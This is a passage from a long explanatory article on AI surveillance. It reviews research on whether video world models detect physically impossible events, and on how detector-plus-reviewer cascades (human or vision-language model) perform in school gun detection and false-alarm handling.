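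To measure surprise, researchers show the trained model the first few frames of a new video, hide the frames that follow, and measure its prediction error. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) reports results on three sets of matched videos. V-JEPA picked the impossible video in 98 per cent of pairs on IntPhys, 66 per cent on GRASP and 62 per cent on InfLevel. A model trained to predict pixels and two large vision-language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did little better than untrained networks.

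These are best-case figures, because the team chose the number of visible frames that worked best for each model and physical principle. Results also varied a lot between principles. One version of V-JEPA scored 98 per cent on GRASP's videos about support, which show, for example, that an unsupported object should fall. But untrained networks scored 58 per cent, so the videos contained some cues to the answer that a network could use without training. On collisions, and on whether solid objects can pass through each other, V-JEPA did not reliably beat an untrained network. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such interactions may be too rare in the training videos, or that V-JEPA may need a higher frame rate to follow them.

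A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of tutorial videos still scored above 70 per cent on every principle in IntPhys. On that test's private videos, V-JEPA did at least as well as people recruited online on every principle. The team concluded that a system can learn some intuitive physics from general-purpose training, without built-in rules about objects.

### Harder videos

IntPhys 2, which Meta released in 2025, is much harder. Its scenes look more realistic, objects stay out of sight for longer and the camera sometimes moves. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the main set of 1,012 videos, with the older IntPhys for comparison.

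| System | What it predicts | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Representations of hidden parts | 98.3 | 53.8 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Same | 87.2 | 57.5 |
| Cosmos, from Nvidia | Future video | 85.4 | 49.4 |
| VideoMAEv2 | Hidden pixels | 59.4 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Answers in words | 56.4 | 55.6 |
| People | Rated how plausible each video was | not tested here | 96.4 |

V-JEPA 2's 57.5 per cent is 291 of 506 pairs. That is more than guessing would usually produce in a single run, but Bordes and colleagues ran most of the models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result. On a held-out set, V-JEPA 2 scored 56.4 per cent and people scored 92.4 per cent.

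The comparison also favours the video predictors, because they only had to pick the impossible video from each pair, while people rated each video separately. A security system also has to judge single videos, because it never gets a matched video of what should have happened. When Bordes and colleagues tested the predictors on single videos, the predictors' accuracy moved even closer to 50 per cent.

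*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models learn physics better from video of what children see. A V-JEPA model trained on 472 hours of footage from cameras worn by three small children scored 50 per cent on IntPhys 2. In the same evaluation, V-JEPA 2, trained on over 1.7 million hours of video, scored 52 per cent, and a V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours of tutorials scored 54. The researchers suspect that children also learn by pushing, dropping and grasping things, and that a model may need data about actions as well as pictures. They concede that 472 hours is a small fraction of what a child sees. The experiment shows that a modest change of video did not help, but it does not rule out that much more video would.

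A 2026 result complicates their argument. Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026), in *GEOPHYS*, took networks trained only on still images and identified the impossible video in 93.3 per cent of IntPhys 2 pairs, with no training on video or physics. They converted each frame into a representation z and measured the step between neighbouring frames,

v_t = z_(t+1) − z_t

In possible videos, the steps tended to follow a smooth path. When an object vanished or passed through a wall, the path tended to bend sharply or change speed. The method computes how irregular each path is and picks the video in the pair with the more irregular path as the impossible one.

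So the visual information needed to solve these pairs was already there. Internò and colleagues call the link between smooth paths and possible events "purely statistical" and do not argue that the networks reason about physics. Their score would probably not help with the moving box, because a box gliding steadily along a road should trace about as smooth a path as a car does.

### What happens to an object inside a box

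If a camera films a man pulling a box over himself, the most useful thing a model can do is retain the fact that he is inside. This ability is called object permanence, and *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, October 2026) tested it directly in V-JEPA 2. The study hid part of a simple animated scene from the model and counted how often its prediction for the hidden part was closer to a version with a ball there than to one without.

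For a moving ball, the largest share at the moment of hiding was 98 per cent. The version of V-JEPA 2 that the researchers studied most closely had a share of 92 per cent, which fell to zero about a quarter of a second later. When the ball had stopped before it disappeared, that version kept it in 41 per cent of scenes on average, and two other sizes of the model kept it in 16 and 13 per cent.

The team then let an opaque box close over the ball and move away. A simple classifier could still tell from the encoder's representation of the closed box that the ball was inside, with 91 to 100 per cent accuracy over 3.5 seconds. But when the box opened half a second after closing, the same kind of classifier found the ball in only 2 per cent of the predictor's outputs. The encoder had kept the information, but the predictor hardly used it. Nvidia's Cosmos retained a ball inside a still box but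 not inside a moving one.

The researchers used simple drawn scenes, with 60 examples for each measurement, and did not test the newer V-JEPA 2.1. One version of V-JEPA 2 also kept track of a moving ball for 1.1 seconds when they hid most of the rest of the picture too, as in its original training. The finding therefore concerns how these models use their information under particular conditions, and training can change how they use it. After 3,000 more training steps on artificial scenes with containers, the predictor kept the ball in the box every time.

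That extra training also raised the model's score on IntPhys from 84.2 to 93.3 per cent, but training on similar scenes without the container exercise raised it to 94.3 per cent. A model can evidently improve on the benchmark without learning to keep track of what is in a box, so the first gain is not good evidence that IntPhys measures object permanence.

Other researchers are building training material for the missing skill. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents 1.5 million short animations, some of which show objects inside containers that move or swap places. In a blind comparison by 20 people, a video generator trained on these animations ranked first among the four models that continue a given video, and third among all 14 tested. The rankings don't measure how often the generator put the object back in the right box.

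### Surprise at the wrong thing

An alarm based on surprise needs the prediction error to rise when something impossible happens and stay low otherwise. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) tested this in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*. Their animations showed a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In each setting, the ball either stopped at platform height or kept falling. Stopping is physically possible only on the platform, and falling further only through the opening.

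V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the ball stopped, whether over the opening or the platform, so it tended to be right over the opening and wrong over the platform. The error apparently depended on what the ball did, regardless of whether anything was there to stop it. The researchers also set a single threshold using separate clips and applied it to new ones. It flagged about 69 per cent of the possible events, including every ball that came to rest on a solid platform. The overall accuracy they reported, 53.9 per cent, implies that it also flagged roughly 77 per cent of the impossible events, so an alert was very weak evidence that something impossible had happened.

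In another of their tests, replacing a video with a single repeated frame raised the error of a smaller V-JEPA 2 model, although nothing in the repeated frame moves. Xie and Alanwar showed V-JEPA 2 films in which an object impossibly leaves a closed hand. They similarly found that the model's error followed the amount of motion and never the moment that people found surprising.

The location of the error also matters. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) marked when and where each impossible event became visible, then compared the error there with the error over the whole frame. In one pair, the difference had the correct sign in the marked region (0.069) but the wrong sign when averaged over the whole frame (−0.017). In another pair, the model got the right answer over the whole frame because of errors in parts of the picture unrelated to the event.

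The two measurements disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs (28.7 per cent) for one model at an early stage of training. That model was right on only 66 pairs using the whole frame and 71 using the marked region, while guessing would have got about 75 right. At this level of accuracy, the two measurements can easily disagree by chance. By the end of training they agreed on about 89 per cent of pairs, but overall accuracy was still near 50 per cent, so the agreement was not a sign of understanding.

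Models may hold more physical information than their surprise reflects. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal states of video generators. The best classifier judged single videos from IntPhys and InfLevel correctly 81 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for the same approach with V-JEPA 2. But using this information requires labelled examples of impossible events, so the system becomes a supervised detector of the violations on its list.

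A model can also be about as accurate as people but get different cases wrong. In the Physion test, people and models watch the start of an animation and predict whether two objects will touch. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, found that V-JEPA 2, with a classifier trained on about 8,000 labelled animations, was right 73.2 per cent of the time and people 74.2. But the majority verdicts of the model and of people differed on 26.4 per cent of the animations, compared with 4.8 per cent for two random halves of the human group. The model did better on linked objects and worse on falling dominoes, where a person can imagine each domino hitting the next.

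Systems that measure a scene explicitly can do better than those that only generate a likely future. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of nearly identical pictures with opposite outcomes, such as a box placed just short of or just past the point where it would fall off a table. A model had to get both right, so guessing scored 25 per cent. The best of 11 video generators scored 18.3 per cent. A generator that always gave both pictures the same outcome would score zero, so a score below guessing suggests that the models often did this.

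A vision-language model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, changed its answer for 61 per cent of the small shifts that altered the outcome, and for 15 per cent of equally large shifts that did not. A coding agent that measured distances in the picture came close to the true tipping point. Passing its measurements to a physics engine changed hardly any of the outcomes, so the difficulty was in locating the box rather than in the physics.

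### A moving box is possible

The tests of surprise use events that never happen outside films and animations, so even a perfect score would show only that a model can recognise such events. The Marines who hid under a cardboard box to creep up on a robot broke no physical law, and neither does a box moved by wind, a trolley or a string. A model that had learned physics perfectly would not classify the scene as impossible, and would have to work out why the box was moving.

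Young children seem to treat a moving box this way. *Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration* reports that five-month-olds who had seen a box start to move by itself were not surprised when it later reversed direction, stayed still when something hit it, or hung in mid-air. Infants who had seen only a hand push the same box were surprised by these events. The first group had apparently concluded that this was a different kind of box.

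Infants do not always infer that a self-propelled box has something inside. *There's something inside* reports that they show no surprise when the box turns out to be hollow, unless it has features such as fur or they have seen a person interact with it socially. The paper also notes that motion with an external cause, such as a hand pushing the box, gives no information about the object itself.

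Slightly older children may also look for causes out of view. In an experiment in *Mind the Gap*, toddlers saw a block move towards a base, after which a toy airplane lit up or moved. They treated the block as the cause only if the block was already moving when it came into view. The proposed explanation is that they assumed someone had pushed it. *Toddlers infer unobserved causes for spontaneous events* makes the broader claim stated in its title.

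### Working out what moved the box

The odds form of Bayes' rule, used earlier for confidence scores, can combine a box's movement with what is known about its possible causes. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that one box in 100,000 hides a person and that a hidden person moves the box half the time. An empty box moves without a visible cause once in 10,000 observations, because of wind, a slope or a passing lorry. Then

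odds of a person inside = odds before × (how often an occupied box moves / how often an empty box moves)

= (1 / 100,000) × (0.5 / 0.0001) = 0.05

Seeing the box move multiplies the odds that a person is hidden inside by 5,000, but the probability is still only about 5 per cent. If the box then moves steadily towards the observer, and such motion is 20 times as likely with a person inside as without, the odds become even, a probability of 50 per cent.

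The result depends heavily on the setting. The surprise in the table is −log₂ of the total probability that a box moves without a visible cause, whether or not someone is inside.

| Setting | Boxes that hide a person | Empty boxes that move | Surprise at the movement | Chance of a person inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 13.2 | 5% |
| Windy yard | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 0.05% |
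| Locked storeroom | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 17.3 | 83% |
| Checkpoint that people try to sneak past | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10.7 | 83% |

The movement at the checkpoint is less surprising than the one in the first row, yet it is far more likely to mean that somebody is inside. No threshold on surprise can raise an alert at the checkpoint without also raising one for the first example. An anomaly detector learns the total probability of movement,

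p(movement) = Σ p(cause) × p(movement given that cause)

whereas the odds depend on how much each cause contributes to the sum. Two scenes can have the same total and very different causes.

The calculation also needs the object's class, because the same motion would be normal for a ball or a dog. A supervised detector can supply the class if "box" is on its list, but it scores each frame separately, so its scores don't include motion, which a tracker can measure. An anomaly detector can learn how often things move at a particular site without representing wind, trolleys or people in boxes as separate explanations. Neither detector alone provides a list of causes or an estimate of how common each one is.

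Leaving a cause off the list distorts the answer. Suppose one box in 10,000 hides an animal that moves the box half the time. Boxes without a person inside then move 1.5 times in 10,000 observations instead of once, and the chance of a person in the first example falls from about 5 per cent to about 3, so a system that had never considered animals would overestimate the threat. A visible cause has a much larger effect. If someone is pushing the box on a trolley, it would move whether or not anybody was inside, so the chance of a person inside returns to about 1 in 100,000.

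A site could estimate some of these rates by counting how often boxes move in its own footage of ordinary days. It could not count how many boxes hide a person, because there would be almost none and the camera would not see the people inside. If one box in 10,000 hid a person, instead of one in 100,000, the probability in the first example would be 33 per cent. At one in a million, it would be 0.5 per cent.

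The system also has to avoid counting the same movement twice. A box that has started to slide in the wind will probably still be sliding in the next frame, so the second frame adds little evidence. If the system multiplied the odds by 5,000 again, they would rise from 0.05 to 250, and it would calculate a 99.6 per cent chance that an empty box had a person inside.

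## Does a second look by a person or a general model supply the missing judgement?

A reviewer who checks alerts can cause the same double counting as successive frames of the moving box. If a glint and a curled hand lead both a detector and a person looking at the same frame to report a gun, the two reports together provide little more evidence than one.

Commercial gun detection depends on human reviewers. At ZeroEyes, they work at the company's headquarters, according to News 6. Engineers call this arrangement a cascade. A fast first stage examines everything and passes a small share to a slower, more careful second stage, which can be a person or a vision-language model. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) gives the Viola-Jones face detector as a classic example. It used simple classifiers to discard most regions without a face, so the complex classifiers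 had fewer regions to examine.

Some newer cascades call the second model only when the first is unsure. That saves computing but would suit a gun detector poorly. With a cut-off of 0.85, the Kenwood frame, which allegedly scored 0.90, would not have reached the second model.

A reviewer who sees only flagged images can cancel alerts but cannot catch guns the detector missed. If the detector flags 95 of 100 guns and the reviewer accepts 95 per cent of those, about 90 lead to an alert. The detector therefore needs a low threshold, so that it misses fewer guns. *Intelligent Image Search Algorithms Fusing Visual Large Models* (2025) describes a system that looks for ten kinds of vehicle component, using a detector trained to favour recall. Its best detector found only 83 per cent, so the system asks a general model about any component the detector did not find with confidence. A school could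 copy this only by sending the general model nearly every frame, which would be 342 million a day on the earlier guess for Baltimore County.

### When both stages make the same mistake

Suppose a detector raises 1,000 false flags and a reviewer wrongly confirms 5 per cent of harmless images as threats, regardless of the detector's output. Then 50 false alerts remain. Now suppose half of the flags are strong look-alikes, which the reviewer confirms 60 per cent of the time.

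| | Ordinary errors (500) | Strong look-alikes (500) | Total passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer with independent errors | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Reviewer who shares the detector's errors | 25 | 300 | 325 |
| A second such reviewer after the first | 1 | 180 | 181 |

In the bottom row, the second reviewer removes fewer than half of the remaining errors because nearly all of them are look-alikes. If the reviewers' errors had been independent, the second reviewer would have cut 50 errors to about 3.

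Shared errors also make a reviewer's "yes" weaker evidence of a gun. If reviewers accept 95 per cent of real guns and their errors are independent of the classifier's, a yes multiplies the odds of a gun by 0.95 / 0.05, or 19. With the shared errors in the table, it multiplies them by 0.95 / 0.325, or about 3. For a strong look-alike, the factor is only about 1.6.

Whether a second reviewer repeats a detector's error depends on the object. The early detector in *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* mistook both a mobile phone and an infrared thermometer for firearms. A person would probably recognise the phone in a clear picture. The thermometer has a pistol grip and a trigger, so a person could easily mistake it for a gun in a small or dark picture.

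Ma, Yan and Wu (2026), in *Where Does Proposal Selection Fail?*, measured something similar with systems that look for an object described in words. When nothing in the picture belonged to the requested category, a detector's threshold wrongly accepted 44.2 per cent of requests, while a vision-language model's yes-or-no check accepted 0.9 per cent. On harder cases the rates rose to 80.7 and 9.2 per cent. The rates are approximate because some of the labels were wrong.

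If half of the requests were hard, the check would accept 5.1 per cent of all requests, but about 6.3 per cent of those that had already passed the detector. This increase is much smaller than in the invented example, and the check would still remove more than nine out of ten of the detector's errors.

### What a second look can add

A reviewer is most useful with information that the detector did not have. Matthews lists an enlarged crop among the things Omnilert's notifications can include, but the crop has no more detail than the original frame. It also highlights the suspected weapon, so the reviewer starts from the detector's conclusion. The video that can accompany the crop is more useful, since seeing a hand go from a bag to a mouth shows that the person is eating.

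Mandal, Patra and Mahant (2026), in *Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning*, use a vision-language model for the second look. When their detector finds a gun, knife or blunt object, the model screens a few frames from about five seconds of video around the detection. If the behaviour looks suspicious, it analyses the frames in more detail and writes a report. They tested only the detector, which found 75.7 per cent of the objects, so the benefit of the second look is unknown.

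A picture of the same place at another time can also help. *AI4Fire* (2026) asked six vision-language models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, to find wildfire smoke in 224 camera frames, half of them clear. The models found 51 to 64 per cent of the smoke from single frames and 55 to 74 per cent when they also had a reference frame. None missed smoke with the reference frame that it had found without one. But the false-alarm rate on clear frames rose for four of the models, from at most 2.4 per cent to between 2.4 and 6.0 per cent.

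A second camera could add a wider view. A reviewer at a company's headquarters also doesn't know the school's calendar, or which adult is the armed resource officer, unless the school tells them. The school could easily do so, and the same information could go in a vision-language model's instructions.

### People and rare targets

People miss targets more often when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. When they cut the share of images with a target from 50 to 1 per cent, the miss rate rose from 7 to 30 per cent, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts. Researchers have since found the effect in many other tasks, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in trained radiologists and US airport screeners.

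Fewer than one in several thousand of the raw flags from Baltimore County's cameras led to a call to the police, a far lower rate than any in Wolfe's experiment. If the software flagged 80 per cent of visible guns and reviewers missed 30 per cent of those, the two together would catch only 56 per cent of visible guns.

But checking a flagged image is a different task from searching a suitcase. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets become rare, people look directly at fewer of the objects. They also become less willing to say that a target is present, which lowers both hits and false alarms. When software has drawn a box around an object, the first change matters less, but the box may not prevent the second.

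Researchers disagree about how much of the effect comes from failing to see the target. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people sometimes get into the habit of pressing the "absent" button and press it too soon. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that most of these misses disappeared when people could correct their last answer. Two years later Michael Van Wert, Todd Horowitz and Wolfe replied that people still often missed some kinds of rare target. An undo button on the reviewing screen would be a sensible precaution whichever side is right.

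The effect is hard to remove. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. A vendor could try this by adding staged gun images to its reviewers' queue, which would also show how many gun alerts they wrongly cancel.

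### People and automated advice

Other research suggests that human review may still leave too many alarms, because people tend to accept a machine's output. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. The least experienced readers were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent. An alert differs from a medical rating, but it also gives reviewers an answer before they look.

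Haste makes this worse. In 2001, Keith Payne briefly showed people a Black or a white face and then a gun or a hand tool. When they had to answer quickly, they mistook tools for guns more often after a Black face. Without the deadline, the bias affected how quickly they answered but not how accurately. Andrew Todd and colleagues found a similar bias in 2016 with the faces of five-year-old boys. Researchers dispute whether this carries over to trained people. Lois James and colleagues reported, also in 2016, that police officers in a simulator were less likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects than unarmed white ones.

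These experiments prompted people with faces, not alerts, so they are only indirect evidence about how people respond to alerts. They are more relevant to the suspicion of Taki Allen's family that race played a part at Kenwood. The inspector general reasoned that the software ignores race, but that would not apply to the people who reviewed its alert. A vendor could test its reviewers by showing them staged images in which students of different races hold the same objects.

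Reviewers can therefore err in either direction. Omnilert's staff rejected 96 per cent of initial flags, but the strong look-alikes at Kenwood and Oviedo got past the companies' reviewers. This fits the pattern in the table of shared errors. The public record contains almost nothing about reviewers cancelling alerts for real guns.

### General models as alarm checkers

Vision-language models have biases of their own, although they don't tire or rush. *Better Safe Than Sorry?* (Choi, Lee and Song, 2025) tested 17 models on 100 pairs of similar generated pictures, one showing an emergency and the other a safe scene, such as a person receiving CPR and a CPR class with a mannequin. Asked whether each scene looked dangerous or safe, each model recognised between 70 and 100 per cent of the emergencies but also called between 31 and 96 per cent of the safe scenes dangerous. Most of these errors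 came from misjudging what the scene meant rather than misidentifying what was in it.

All 17 models wrongly judged seven of the 100 safe scenes dangerous, so a vote among them would not have cleared those seven. Given the models' individual error rates, independent errors would have led all 17 to misjudge the same safe scene only about once in 8,000 scenes. The models are from 2025 or earlier, but the result is a reason not to treat agreement between models as separate confirmation. Telling the models to choose "dangerous" only for a clear and immediate risk reduced false alarms but made them miss more emergencies.

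Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, looked for the cause in two small models. The test used 355 pairs of edited photographs of a building site, with the same worker either close to an excavator or far away. One model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, called 74 per cent of the "far" scenes hazardous, but only 11 per cent of the scenes with the worker removed. The other called every scene hazardous. For both models, the worker's presence mattered two to three times as much as the worker's position.

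On unedited photographs, Qwen caught 65 of 70 real violations but cleared only 8 of 70 safe scenes. As an alarm checker, it would have cancelled 11 per cent of the false alarms and 7 per cent of the real ones, so its verdict is almost worthless. Its internal states contained better information than its answers reflected, and a simple classifier trained on them could often tell "near" from "far". Using the classifier to correct Qwen's answers raised the share of safe edited scenes it cleared from 36 to 58 per cent without making it miss more hazards. On the unedited photographs, however, the classifier did no better than guessing.

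Other tests found the opposite bias. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite whether clips of one to three seconds showed anything anomalous. With one typical wording and three-second clips from ShanghaiTech, everything it flagged was anomalous, but it flagged only 4.5 per cent of the anomalies. Adding the names of the dataset's anomalies to the prompt raised this to 53 per cent, though precision fell to 81 per cent. The improvement came from giving the model a list of targets, so the model may be less help with unlisted threats.

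The difference comes partly from the questions. Choi and colleagues asked about danger, while Yao and colleagues asked about anomalies. In both studies, changing the wording shifted the balance between false alarms and misses. A prompt therefore works partly as a threshold, and a school would need labelled alerts from its own cameras to choose the wording.

Two cascades gave more encouraging results. *What "Not" to Detect* (2025) used a general model to check a detector's crops, on a test with descriptions that exclude something, such as a person without a helmet. The check raised the detection score from 36.8 to 54.4, and the score reached 58.4 when the detector was also retrained for such descriptions. The check still helped after retraining, but it was slow.

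Thuau, Gran and colleagues (2026), in *Parser-Free VLM Verification for Federated Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection*, used a small anomaly scorer to choose suspicious segments of video for a vision-language model to check. On UCF-Crime, the vision-language model checked only about a quarter of the segments. When it gave written verdicts, only 5 of 14 prompts improved on the scorer alone. Results were steadier when the team asked whether the scene was normal and used the probability that the model gave to "No". From a starting value of about 84, AUROC rose by 1.1 points with one vision-language model and 1.5 with the other. Average precision, which depends more on how many of the highest-ranked segments are real anomalies, rose by 4.6 and 7.7 points.

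The first stage also kept the second from flagging too many segments. When the team asked one of the models, Qwen3-VL-2B, about every segment, it labelled 88.6 per cent of them anomalous.

*Cerberus* (2025) concludes that full vision-language models are too slow to analyse all surveillance video live. Speed should not be a serious problem in a gun-detection cascade, where the model checks only the images that the detector flags. Baltimore County's software raises about 350 raw flags per school day on the earlier estimate, and one copy of a model could check them all in about an hour at ten seconds each. The share of real guns that the model would wrongly dismiss matters more, and none of these studies measured it on school cameras.

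### Comparing the combined designs

The designs can be compared on the four cases from the earlier table: a visible gun, a chip bag that looks like one, a person under a moving box and a sousaphone. A system that combines an anomaly score with a supervised detector can raise an alert when either score is high or only when both are.

| Design | Data needed | Improves | Still gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
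| Supervised detector with look-alike training | Labelled guns and look-alikes, preferably from the same cameras | Chip bag, if similar objects were in the training set | Misses the person under the box; flags unfamiliar look-alikes |
| Supervised detector or anomaly score | Labelled guns, plus ordinary footage from each site | Person under the box | Flags the chip bag and the sousaphone |
| Supervised detector and anomaly score together | Same | Chip bag, where snacks are common | Misses the person under the box, and guns in scenes that look ordinary |
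| Supervised detector, then general model | Labelled guns, plus labelled alerts to choose the prompt and threshold | Chip bag, if the general model recognises it | Misses the person under the box; accepts strong look-alikes; cancels some real guns |

Suppose the detector catches 80 per cent of visible guns, the anomaly score catches 70 per cent, and their errors are independent. Raising an alert when either one flags an image catches 94 per cent of the guns, while requiring both catches 56 per cent. The "either" rule also sends reviewers every harmless oddity the anomaly score flags, so it suits a fenced yard at night, where little should move, better than a school at lunchtime.

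For a school mainly worried about a visible gun, look-alike training seems the best first step. It reduces shared errors during training and has the strongest before-and-after evidence: false detections on driving footage fell from 701 to 133. A general model could then check the remaining detections, and a person could decide on any that the model rejects but the detector scored highly.

None of the three designs that only filter or retrain the gun detector detects the person under the box. An anomaly detector followed by a general model might, since the first could flag the movement and the second could look for its cause. This combination might also dismiss the sousaphone. Thuau and colleagues' cascade has this structure, but they tested it on recorded crimes and accidents, so it is unclear how well the general model would judge a box.

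### Should a doubtful alert reach the police?

ZeroEyes argues for forwarding doubtful alerts. Its co-founder Sam Alaimo told The Washington Post that superintendents and police chiefs want an alert even when there is only "a fraction of a doubt". The company hires reviewers with military or police experience and says it has detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years. Carder (2026) reports in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* that an AI system in one district identified six real firearms.

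The shooting at Antioch High School shows how serious a missed weapon can be. The school's system cost over a million dollars but did not flag the attacker's pistol, according to PCWPlus' *Pert indított egy iskolai lövöldözés túlélője az AI-fegyverfelismerő cég ellen*, a Hungarian report on the survivor's lawsuit. The shooting is weaker support for passing on doubtful alerts. The Post, citing CNN, says the attacker was too far from the cameras for the system to detect the weapon, so reviewers had no alert to pass on.

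Critics reply that the uncertainty in a detection is lost before the alert reaches the police. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union expects a reviewer who is told that a computer has detected a gun, and that seconds matter, to "err on the side of saying it's a weapon". Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network warns of alarm fatigue and of the danger when armed officers enter a school looking for a shooter. David Riedman, who founded the K-12 School Shooting Database and worked briefly at ZeroEyes before being terminated, calls such systems unproven.

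The disagreement depends partly on numbers that nobody has measured. Suppose an early alert saves one life on average in a real attack, and one in 100,000 armed responses to false alerts kills somebody. If only deaths count, a school should call the police whenever an alert has a better than 1 in 100,000 chance of being real, and Alaimo is right about even very doubtful alerts. But if the school also decides that 1,000 episodes like Kenwood, with teenagers handcuffed at gunpoint, are as bad as one death, the alert needs a chance of about 1 in 1,000.

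Alaimo defended the Oviedo alert by saying it was better to send the police than not to. But a school can send an officer and have someone check a second camera while the officer is on the way. An officer who hears that the evidence is one unclear picture can approach differently. At Oviedo, the officer heard about the possible band instrument only after searching classrooms for a gunman.
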